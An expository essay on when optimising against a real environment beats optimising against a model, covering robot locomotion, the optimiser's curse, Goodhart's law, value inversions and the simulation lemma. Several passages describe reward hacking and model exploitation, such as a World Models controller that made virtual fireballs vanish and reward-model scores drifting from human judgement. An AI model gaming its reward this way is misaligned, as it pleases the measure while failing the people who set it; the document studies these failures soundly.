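# When optimising against the real environment beats optimising against a model of it

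## Scoring candidates on the real system or on a model of it

Optimisation is the search for a design, a setting or a rule of behaviour that does well by some measure. Engineers optimise aircraft wings and chemical plants, and AI companies optimise robots and language models. Each option the search could choose is a candidate, and the search needs a way to score candidates. One way is to try them on the real environment, which is the system where people will use the result, including those people. The other is to use a model, which here means anything that predicts how a candidate would do without trying it. Models are cheaper than real trials, which are also slow and sometimes dangerous. But most models contain errors, and a search through enough candidates can pick one that scores well only because of an error.

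A candidate can be a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies for humanoid robots to walk at whatever speed an operator commands. They used a simulator, a model of an environment that people build by hand from known rules or physics. One graphics card simulated thousands of copies of the robot at once as they walked and fell, while the program shoved them, roughened the ground and varied their masses and friction. This produced a walking policy in fifteen minutes, and the team then ran policies from the simulator on two makes of physical humanoid.

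In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot, 56 centimetres tall, as it walked on a treadmill. A robot arm supported it by elastic ropes, lowered it gradually as training went on, and lifted it back up when it failed. Twenty minutes of real training doubled its walking speed. But the starting policy came from simulation, and the real training adjusted only a short list of numbers inside it that encode the robot's physics. The two results don't settle which method is better, since the robots and the starting points differ. The need for the arm and ropes does suggest why most people simulate. A humanoid that explores freely can damage itself, something has to stand it up after every fall, and a physical robot often has no sensor for the quantity that training should reward.

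### Propose, score, keep

Both teams ran the same loop, in which they proposed a candidate, scored it, kept what did well and built the next proposal on it. Evolutionary algorithms show this loop most plainly. Eiben and Smith (2015), in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, describe them as generate-and-test methods that keep a population of candidates. The algorithm measures each candidate's fitness, favours the fitter ones when picking parents, and makes new candidates by random change (mutation) or by mixing parents (recombination).

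*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) gives an example in which two small wheeled robots have to find a patch of food on the floor of a one-metre arena. They can detect the food only by driving over it. Identical copies of one neural network, with 1,768 adjustable numbers, steer both robots. The algorithm starts with 48 random networks and runs each through six one-minute episodes. A network's fitness is the share of the time that its robots spend over the food. The ten best networks pass unchanged into the next generation. For each of the other 38 places, the algorithm picks two parents at random from the best 25, takes each number from one parent or the other, and sometimes adds a little random noise. It then scores the new 48 on fresh episodes and repeats the process for 150 generations. On physical robots, this would take 43,200 minutes,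 or thirty days of continuous driving. In simulation it took about six hours on a desktop computer.

Reinforcement learning usually works on one policy instead of a population. The policy acts, a number called the reward records how well it did, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. In model-based design, an engineer writes equations for a bridge or a crane, tries dimensions on paper or in software until the calculated results are acceptable, and builds only the final design, so the first real trial comes at the end.

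The search loop can take its scores from the real system or from a model of it. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) gives the example of someone searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. With a balance, they can compare each rock first to the reference and then to the best rock so far. Or they can weigh every rock beforehand, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons on the numbers. More can go wrong with the spreadsheet, because the scale may drift, the file may get corrupted, and somebody has to find the chosen rock again. However, the spreadsheet can be reused for later searches, provided its maker anticipated them. A reader of the essay pointed out that a table of masses doesn't help someone who wants the most beautiful rock.

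### Where candidates come from and what scores them

Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, warns against confusing two ways something can become good at producing an outcome. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the resistant ones survive, without foreseeing anything. A hacker gets into a secure system by working out how to do it. Douglas calls the first selective and the second predictive. He thinks predictive optimisers succeed in new situations to the extent that their picture of the world still holds, while selection tends to create things that do poorly outside the conditions that shaped them.

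That distinction concerns how candidates arise. Whether they are scored on the real system or on a model of it is a separate question, and all four combinations exist. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because they coincide in the familiar cases, where evolution works blindly on the real world and planners think ahead using a model.

Natural evolution combines blind variation with scoring in the real environment, and engineers have done the same. Eiben and Smith mention control strategies for container cranes that were evolved using fitness values from a physical crane, and *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) reports evolving a physical robot's body through real trials alone. Scoring blind variations on a model is far more common. Montes-Gonzalez's robots were evolved this way, as are most robots in evolutionary robotics. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology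 and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) explains why this is common, because in a simulator only computing power limits how many evaluations one can run and how fast. A method can therefore be called evolutionary even if none of its candidates were scored on the real system.

A route planner plans ahead by comparing roads on a stored map, so its scores come from a model. A careful experimenter also plans ahead, but gets scores from the real system, using the results so far to choose the most useful next test and then running it. Demski notes in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that some algorithms work this way when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. They fit a model of how scores vary across candidates and use it to choose the test points that will reveal the most, but they still judge candidates by the test results.

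Douglas classes gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, as selective. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each of a network's adjustable numbers would improve the score, then changes them all slightly in that direction. A commenter objected that this involves no pool of candidates and no acceptance or rejection. Another reader replied that one can see gradient descent as choosing among all the possible small steps, with about as little foresight as natural selection has. Someone else wondered whether prediction is also a kind of selection, since we consider several hypotheses in our heads and keep the one that fits. Douglas's post already grants that the binary isn't perfect, and a separate comment by Douglas places cultural change in a "weird middle area" between evolution and careful optimisation.

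The objection seems right about the mechanism, and it matters for the choice of scorer. A gradient carries more information than a bare score, but a search can calculate it exactly only by differentiating whatever produces the score, which is impossible with a physical system such as a treadmill. A real trial gives only an outcome, so the learner has to estimate from many varied trials which changes would improve the score. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) shows that a model can offer exact gradients as well as cheaper trials. Its walking method, XSoma, trains a world model, which is a model of an environment learned from data, and lets the policy act inside it for about a second at a time. XSoma then differentiates through the model to calculate how each number in the policy affected the reward. It reached a walking target set for the method of Seo and colleagues after an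 eighth of the simulator steps, in 46 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards. However, the data came from a simulator, so the world model approximates a simulator that itself approximates a robot, and Bohlinger and Peters have yet to try the result on a physical one.

Layers of this kind are common. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a fast inner loop inside a slow outer one. The inner loop learns from few samples but may optimise for the wrong thing, and the outer loop constrains it through real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy. The outer loop is slow partly because real outcomes can carry so little information. Bankruptcy, for example, gives a company a single bit of feedback on millions of decisions. Seo and colleagues describe a similar process in robot development, where a team trains in simulation, deploys, discovers a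 mismatch, corrects the simulator and trains again. In practice, the choice is often how frequently to score candidates on the real system and how far to let the search run on the model in between.

### What happens, and how good it is

A scorer does two jobs. It has to work out what would happen if the agent followed a candidate policy, and it has to judge how good that would be. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual formalism, in which a transition function $T(s,a)$ gives the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s)$ assigns each state a number. The first is the dynamics, the second the reward. A model consists of an estimate of each, $\hat T$ and $\hat R$. Write $J(\pi; T, R)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average. A search on the model finds

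$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi; \hat T, \hat R),$$

whereas its owner cares about $J(\hat\pi; T, R)$, where $R$ measures what they actually want. An agent that could predict its environment perfectly would have no need to interact with it in order to learn, as *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes, but the best policy for an approximate model may do worse in the true environment.

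Errors in $\hat T$ and $\hat R$ cause different problems. If $\hat T$ is wrong, the search may choose candidates that score well only because of the error, which is called model exploitation. If $\hat R$ is wrong, the search may raise the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and a better physics engine doesn't fix it.

Errors in the dynamics can be mundane. Montes-Gonzalez found that the simulator's collision software added about a millimetre to the robots' wheels, which made them drive 5% too fast. After the correction, the simulated robot reached 0.1255 metres per second against an expected 0.1256, but the expected figure came from the specification in another simulator, so the match is weak evidence of how a physical robot would move. World models can also be wrong where they have no data. In one version of XSoma, all the simulated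 robots added random noise to their actions while they gathered experience. After about 45 minutes of training, robots running the policy without noise sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of test episodes. The training data contained no noise-free actions, and the problem went away once half of the robots acted without noise.

XSoma also shows that one part of a scorer can be exact while another is an estimate. The world model predicts only how the robot moves. Everything else, including the height of the ground under the feet, the reward and the test for a fall, is calculated exactly from the predicted states. The reward is exact only in the sense that it follows a formula, which people designed. The version that Seo and colleagues use has fewer than ten terms, including credit for matching the commanded speed and staying up, and penalties for crossed feet, a tilted torso and jerky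 movements. The formula is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want, which is a robot that walks well.

In the treadmill experiment, by contrast, gravity, motors and friction were all real, but the reward was an indirect measure of walking speed. A robot on a treadmill stays more or less in place, so its measured speed through the room is near zero. Hu and colleagues therefore rewarded the speed of the belt, which a controller adjusted according to the pull on the arm and the lean of the robot's torso. This reward was accurate only while the belt kept pace with the walking. The arm also supported the robot, so the dynamics weren't quite those of a robot walking on its own. When the team kept the arm high throughout training, the reward climbed quickly because the robot used this support, then collapsed in tests with the arm lower. A trial on physical hardware still misleads if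 the conditions differ from those in which the hardware will have to work.

The same goes for an online shop that tries page layouts on live customers and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. The shop observes real behaviour, but if it wants customers to find what they need, clicks are only a proxy for that. Training a language model to give better answers often works this way too. The answers are real text, but having a person judge each one would take too long, so a reward model, trained to predict how people would judge an output, scores them instead. Experiments can measure how far its scores drift from human judgement.

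### Models without error

Sometimes the model and the real system are the same. A chess program uses the actual rules of chess, so a checkmate in the program is a real checkmate. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, which is what it means for a formal proof to be correct. A search can optimise against such a scorer without limit, because no candidate can score well and then fail on the real system.

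The rules of a game determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, but they don't predict what a particular opponent will do. A program also usually can't follow every line of play to the end, so, as Demski notes, game-playing programs use approximate evaluations of the positions they reach, and those can be wrong. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

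### What different kinds of evidence can show

Outside these exact cases, the better scorer depends on how large the model's errors are, how much a real trial costs and how strongly the search optimises. No single kind of evidence covers all three. Mathematical results give precise conditions, but only for errors and searches simple enough to express in equations. Industrial records can show that real trials pay for themselves in a running plant, but operators have little reason to run a model-based search alongside for comparison. A single evolved circuit, like the one Adrian Thompson evolved on a physical chip, is enough to show that a real trial can find something a simulator leaves out, but not how often to expect that.

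Robot experiments can give the fairest comparison, because a team can train for one task in a simulator, in a world model and on the robot itself, then measure every result on the robot. With language models and reward models, researchers can increase optimisation step by step and measure how far the score diverges from the outcome. However, the outcome in these experiments is often measured with another model, which makes the size of the gap less certain than its direction. Deployed products have real users and real stakes, but they rarely have a control group that outsiders can inspect, and the companies that run them decide which results to publish.

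## Mathematical results on model error and the cost of real trials

### The optimiser's curse

A company that picks the project with the highest estimated value out of many will usually find that it is worth less than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is likely to have a positive error. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. For options one standard deviation apart, the paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected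 to 0.54 in 2007.

The same arithmetic shows how many real trials a model is worth. Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The model's score for a candidate is its true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. Write $M_N$ for the average of the highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, so the winning score averages $M_N\sqrt{1+s^2}$. But only a share $1/(1+s^2)$ of the variation in scores comes from true value, so a candidate's expected true value is its score divided by $1+s^2$. The winner's true value therefore averages

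$$\frac{M_N}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

With $s=1$ and 100 candidates, the winner scores 3.55 on average and is worth 1.77. Someone who tried 17 random candidates on the real system, with exact measurements, would do about as well. Here is the same calculation for other sizes of error, again with 100 candidates:

| Model error ($s$) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Real trials that do as well |
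|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 50 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 17 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 3 |

The worst model gives the winner of a search the highest score, so a high final score is no evidence that the model is good and can be a sign that it is bad.

Whether the model is worth using depends on how much each evaluation costs compared with a real trial. At $s=1$, a hundred model evaluations replace 17 real trials, so they save money if each costs less than about a sixth as much as a trial. In larger searches, each evaluation has to cost even less. Scoring 10,000 candidates on the same model raises the winner's true value only to 2.72, which about 190 real trials would match, so each evaluation would have to cost less than about a fiftieth as much as a trial. Many simulators are well within this limit. For example, the one in which Montes-Gonzalez evolved wheeled robots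 ran about 120 times as fast as physical robots could have driven.

It's usually better to use both the model and real trials. Suppose someone scores 100 candidates on the model with $s=1$, tries the top ten for real and keeps the best. The result averages about 2.4, against 2.51 for trying all 100. Choosing the model's top candidate without any real trials gives 1.77, and trying ten random candidates for real gives 1.54. The combination works well because the model only has to place a good candidate in the top ten, and the real trials then find it.

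Real trials have errors too. A company that tests many website changes on live users and launches the apparent winners will overestimate their effects for the same reason, especially if each test has few users. Repeating a real trial averages out its noise, but rerunning a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient does not remove the error that coefficient causes.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with prior knowledge about such options, which lowers high estimates. In the example with $s=1$, this means halving every score. That corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged, since the same candidate still has the highest score. The choice changes only if the model is more accurate for some candidates than for others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 in a region where $s=2$, and another scores 1 in a region where $s=0.5$. Their expected true values are 0.6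 and 0.8, so the second is the better choice. A search that uses the uncorrected scores will pick the first, and in general it will tend to favour regions where the model is least reliable.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The results above assume normally distributed errors, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Many real errors have heavier tails. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated runner that learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator. A bug like that can add an almost unlimited amount to a score.

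Suppose the chance of an error greater than $x$ falls as $1/x^2$. The largest error is then around 10 among 100 candidates and around 100 among 10,000, while the best true value rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. In a large search, the winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error. If errors are independent of true value, that candidate is no better than average, and one real trial of a random candidate would do as well. Trying the top ten for real still helps, because they resemble ten random candidates, and the best of them has a true value of about 1.54.

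*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves a general version of this. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to the ordinary average as selection gets stronger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) has the opposite result for light tails. If an error above $t+1$ becomes vanishingly rare compared with an error above $t$ as $t$ grows, as it does for normal errors, stronger selection can raise the true value without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises optimising as hard as one likes when the error is light-tailed and holding back when it is heavy-tailed.

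Correlation is a poor guide to which case applies. The model with $s=1$ has a correlation of only 0.71 with true value, yet picking its top 1% works quite well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that with heavier tails, a measure whose correlation with the goal is $\rho$ can backfire when used to select a fraction of candidates smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. For a correlation of 0.99 that threshold is 14%, so using such a measure to choose the best tenth of candidates may be harmful.

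Heavy-tailed errors alone waste the search, but the search does harm if the largest errors belong to the worst candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of true value and constructs such a case, in which increasing the measure reduces the goal. Without independence, light-tailed errors don't guarantee that a larger search will keep finding better candidates either. Suppose a model has normal errors with standard deviation 2 for candidates whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and no error for the rest. Nearly all the top scores then come from candidates in that range with large positive errors, so the winner's expected true value levels off at about 1, however many candidates are searched.

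The tail of the error distribution matters most in these results, but it is also the hardest part to measure in practice. A few hundred random comparisons between model and reality will estimate the typical error well, but may include none of the errors that a search through a million candidates would find. The best way to learn about those errors is to run the search and test its top candidates in the real environment, extending the search a little each time, much as researchers do with reward models.

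### Value inversions

A model's errors in scoring different policies are linked, because one wrong prediction about a state affects the score of every policy that visits that state. A policy search can also change behaviour slightly in any direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when such a model ranks two policies in the wrong order.

As before, $J$ is a policy's average total reward, $T$ the real dynamics and $\hat T$ the model's. A value inversion is a pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

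$$J(\pi;T,R) > J(\pi';T,R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi';\hat T,R) > J(\pi;\hat T,R).$$

So $\pi$ is better in the real environment, but anyone comparing the two on the model would choose $\pi'$. The paper calls $T$ and $\hat T$ exploitable if such a pair of policies exists.

Its main theorem is that an inversion exists on any set of policies that includes some policy and every small variation of it. The exceptions are when every policy has the same value in one of the environments, or when the policies rank in the same order in both.

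At any policy, one direction of change improves real performance fastest, and one improves the model's predicted performance fastest. If these directions differ, then some direction of change improves one score and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

The only exception is when the arrows agree everywhere. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The paper proves that if the arrows agree throughout even a small region, all policies must have the same ranking in the model as in reality. An imperfect model could in principle meet this condition, but only if its error were of a very special kind.

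The theorem also applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable value, and to policies that are almost deterministic, so inversions can occur among policies that sensible training might reach.

Restricting the policies helps more. If a policy has only one adjustable number, raising that number can improve performance both in the model and in reality, without any inversion. Most neural networks have far fewer adjustable numbers than their environments have possible states, so the policies they can represent may be too sparse for the theorem to apply. Even then, nothing guarantees that a particular network avoids the inversions.

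### The same result for rewards

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for rewards. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will choose cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, which is an inversion because the owner values those two rooms more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it sometimes scores two sets of rooms equally when one is better, but there's no inversion among the eight possible sets.

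This safety depends on the robot having a short list of options. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom 90% of the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, which is an inversion. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if the robot can use all random policies, two rewards are free of inversions only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

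They found that, for any finite list of policies and any true reward, there is always a different, non-trivial proxy that never reverses the order of two policies in the list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to that result and shows that there is no equivalent guarantee for models of the environment. The difference arises because the total reward is the sum of the reward in each situation multiplied by how often the policy reaches it. This sum changes linearly with the reward, but changing the dynamics alters how often the policy reaches every later situation, so the effects multiply.

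The paper also shows that for every exploitable model, one can construct a false reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies, but the converse does not hold. For example, if a robot is rewarded only for pressing a particular button, which it can press in any state, no mistake about what happens next can change which policy is better. Rewarding the wrong button can still reverse the ranking.

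A search can still end well when an inversion exists, because it may never have to choose between the two policies involved. Skalse and colleagues point this out and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The theorems also count an inversion of a billionth of a point the same as a catastrophic one, so they need some measure of an inversion's size to be useful in practice.

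### How far ahead a model is safe

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, is the usual tool for bounding these errors. It limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in reality. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. The effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is then roughly the number of steps that matter, and also the highest possible total discounted reward. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, over all states and actions. If the model's rewards are correct, the original lemma limits the error in a policy's value to $\delta h(h-1)$, which grows roughly with the square of the horizon when the horizon is long.

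Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic. The standard proof allows the model to misplace a fresh share $\delta$ of probability at each step, and over a long horizon these shares can add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the predicted and true distributions over states still overlap. At each step they keep at least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap they had, so it can shrink towards zero and never go below it. This gives the bound

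$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta},$$

which is as tight as possible. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 100, the old bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost useless, and the new one is 50. At a horizon of 1,000, the old bound is about ten times the highest possible reward. The new one is 909, which is at least possible, though hardly reassuring.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this bound to calculate a safe horizon. It ignores inversions in which either reality or the model has the two policies within $\varepsilon$ of each other. No larger inversion exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

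$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

When $\varepsilon=1$, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model that misplaces at most 1% of probability ($\delta=0.01$) has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one that misplaces at most 0.01% ($\delta=0.0001$) has a safe horizon of 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. For a robot that chooses an action fifty times a second, 101 steps is about two seconds.

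The following example shows why the limit on the horizon can't be any longer. A machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. It never breaks in mode A and breaks with probability 1% per step in mode B, but the model swaps these probabilities. With a horizon of 11, always using A is worth 11 and always using B is worth 10, while the model gives the opposite values. With any longer horizon, the model still ranks the modes the wrong way round, and the gap between their values is larger than 1.

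A "safe" horizon only rules out pairs of policies whose values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ both in reality and in the model, but in opposite directions. A search will still choose the policy with the higher score in the model, even if the margin is tiny. Suppose the model puts the chance of breakage at 1% per step for mode A and just under 1% for mode B, and the true chances are zero for A and just under 2% for B. The model is off by no more than one percentage point anywhere, the horizon is still 11, and the search picks B. In reality A is worth 11 and B about 9.2, so choosing B loses about 1.8 even though the horizon is safe for $\varepsilon=1$. Lobel and Parr show that choosing the best policy in the model can lose at most twice the bound $B$, which here is 2.

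There are other reasons not to treat the safe horizon as an engineering rule. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions. It also counts any inexact prediction as wrong, however close it is. If a model predicts that a robot's foot will land a tenth of a millimetre from where it does, and the states are fine enough to separate the two positions, then $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon=1$ is two steps. In practice, a controller may well keep working for minutes despite errors of that size.

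$\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, and nobody can measure it for a world model because the worst error may occur where no data was collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for learned models that replaces the worst-case error with the average error on the data and adds a second term for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Engineers can estimate both terms. The second term grows as the search moves away from the behaviour that produced the data, so a model that was accurate when training began may not be accurate for the policy that training produces.

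### Good predictions and bad control

Making the model's predictions more accurate is often not enough, though the bounds could suggest that it is. People train a model to predict well on average, but control may depend on getting a few particular moments right. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run. A physics simulator stood in for the real environment.

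They trained 1,000 world models for the pole and 2,400 for the runner, and compared how well each predicted the next state with how much reward a controller earned by planning with it. On data from expert performances, controllers tended to earn more with models that predicted better. Data that covered the whole range of possible states showed no clear trend. They also followed individual models for the pole through training, and found that the controller's reward peaked and started to fall while the model's predictions were still improving.

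In another test, they started with a model of the pole with which the controller earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its adjustable numbers, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The search found a model that predicted slightly better than the original, but with which the controller earned only 98. The planned movements with the two models were similar except at one moment, when a small difference in the prediction changed the plan. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, but it does show that a good average prediction score can't rule one out.

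Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near the best known path, which helped when datasets were small. But this requires knowing roughly what good behaviour looks like, which is usually what the search is meant to find. The mismatch between model accuracy and task performance also means that a model can be wrong about most of the world and still be good enough for one task.

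### A search that exploits its world model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model and then tested it in the real environment, a video game. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They used the recordings to train one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together the two networks made a virtual version of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 numbers in a controller to make it survive as long as possible in the virtual game.

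In early experiments, the search found controllers that moved so that the virtual monsters never fired. Even when a fireball began to form, the player could make it disappear by moving, which does not work in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage because its inputs included the prediction network's internal state, so the search could look directly for ways to steer the simulation.

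To make this harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the predictions, controlled by a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, and then played each one 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
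| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect virtual scores did no better there than random play. The controller with the best real score had the second-lowest virtual score.

The low temperatures show two kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. At 0.10, the virtual monsters didn't fire at all, whatever the player did. Almost any policy got the maximum score, so the search had nothing to learn from and hardly needed to exploit anything. The second failure, the trick of extinguishing fireballs, is true model exploitation, because it took a search to find. Each temperature is also a different model, so the table doesn't show a value inversion within a single model.

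More randomness helped because a trick that relies on one precise error in the model stops working when the predictions vary. Too much randomness made the virtual game so hard that the controller learned less. The virtual scores did not reveal the best temperature, so Ha and Schmidhuber found it by testing the controllers in the real game, 500 times in all across the five settings. As with the shortlist in the worked example, they searched on the model and then used a few real comparisons to choose among the results.

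### What a model gets out of each real trial

A world model also needs data from real trials, and a method can often use the same trials to learn a policy directly. Methods that do this, called model-free, adjust the policy according to how well each trial went. Model-based methods use the trials to learn how the system works and then calculate a policy from the learned model.

Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two on one of the simplest problems in control. The system has a state $x_t$ made up of $n$ numbers, and the controller sets $d$ inputs $u_t$. The next state is

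$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The task is to keep the state near zero for $T$ steps. The model-based method applies random inputs, estimates $A$ and $B$ from what happens, and calculates the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact. The model-free method is policy gradient, which adds random variations to its inputs and shifts the controller towards the variations that turned out well.

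After $N$ trials, the model-based controller's cost exceeds the best possible cost by an amount proportional to $nd/N$. For basic policy gradient, the excess is at least proportional to $T^2dn^3/N$. Practitioners usually reduce the noise in policy gradient by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of how well the trial would have gone anyway. One common baseline lowers the excess to $Tdn^2/N$, and the best one that Tu and Recht considered lowers it to $d^2n/N$. With $n=10$ state variables, $d=3$ inputs and $T=100$ steps, and ignoring constant factors, the three versions of policy gradient need about a million, a thousand and three times as many trials as the model-based method, respectively.

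Even those figures make policy gradient look better than it would in practice, because Tu and Recht assumed that it had the exact baselines. It would normally have to estimate them, and a good baseline depends on the system's dynamics, which model-free methods are designed to avoid learning. Tu and Recht also proved that, for the systems they considered, no method can improve on $nd/N$ by more than a constant factor.

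The gap arises because the model-based method uses more of the information in each trial. It uses every step to learn how a state and an input lead to the next state. Policy gradient uses only a few measures of how well the trial went, which random noise can easily obscure. Tu and Recht also cite a result by Sun and colleagues about a family of problems in which the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the length of the task for every model-free method, but not for a model-based method.

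All this depends on the model having the right form. Tu and Recht's system is linear, so with enough data the estimates of $A$ and $B$ converge to the true values. They also chose systems simple enough that policy gradient is sure to reach the best controller. If the real system is nonlinear, more data gives the best linear approximation, and the controller keeps some fixed loss $b$ however many trials there are. After $N$ trials its total loss is roughly $b + c/N$, compared with $C/N$ for a direct method, where $C$ is larger than $c$. The direct method does better after $(C-c)/b$ trials, which is 900 when $c=1$, $C=10$ and $b=0.01$.

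This fits a rule of thumb that Tu and Recht report from practitioners, that model-based methods learn faster from limited data but direct methods do better in the end. Halving $b$ doubles the number of trials for which the model-based method stays ahead. Some methods remove the fixed loss without a perfect model. In modifier adaptation, for example, plant engineers use measurements from the running process to correct the model's calculations.

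### Short predictions from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, looked for a compromise in how far the model runs before it returns to real data. In their method, the computer stores every state the policy visits in the real environment. A world model trained on this data starts from a stored state and predicts a few steps ahead under the current policy, producing what researchers call a rollout. The policy learns from many of these short rollouts, then acts in the real environment again, which supplies new data for the model. Errors can build up over only a few steps in each rollout, even if the task lasts a thousand steps.

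*When to Trust Your Model* first derives a worst-case bound that is tightest when the model isn't used at all. Stored real data is accurate but comes from an older policy, while model rollouts follow the current policy but may be inaccurate. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ measure how far the policy has changed since it collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ the model's error on that data. Extending the rollouts from zero steps to one reduces the possible loss from old data in proportion to $\varepsilon_\pi$, but increases the possible loss from model error in proportion to $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi$. The constant of proportionality is the same for both, so the increase is always larger than the reduction.

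The proof includes the $2\varepsilon_\pi$ term because it assumes that the model could be completely wrong about anything the new policy does differently. Janner and colleagues measured the model's error and found that it did increase as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more data. If one replaces the pessimistic term with the model's measured error under the new policy, a one-step rollout is worthwhile whenever that error is smaller than $\varepsilon_\pi$, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data.

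They tested the method on simulated robots, again using the physics simulator in place of the real environment. On a four-legged robot called Ant, it did as well after 300,000 steps as a leading model-free method did after three million. A one-legged robot learned to move in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time, and a two-legged robot in 40 minutes.

For the one-legged robot, it worked best to increase the rollouts gradually from one step to 15, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps produced a worse policy even though they were still fairly accurate, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. Predicted and actual rewards matched closely for this robot, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the reward, whereas the optimiser's curse would lead one to expect overestimates. The method also trained several networks on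 different samples of the data and picked one at random for each prediction, so a policy couldn't exploit any one network's mistakes for long.
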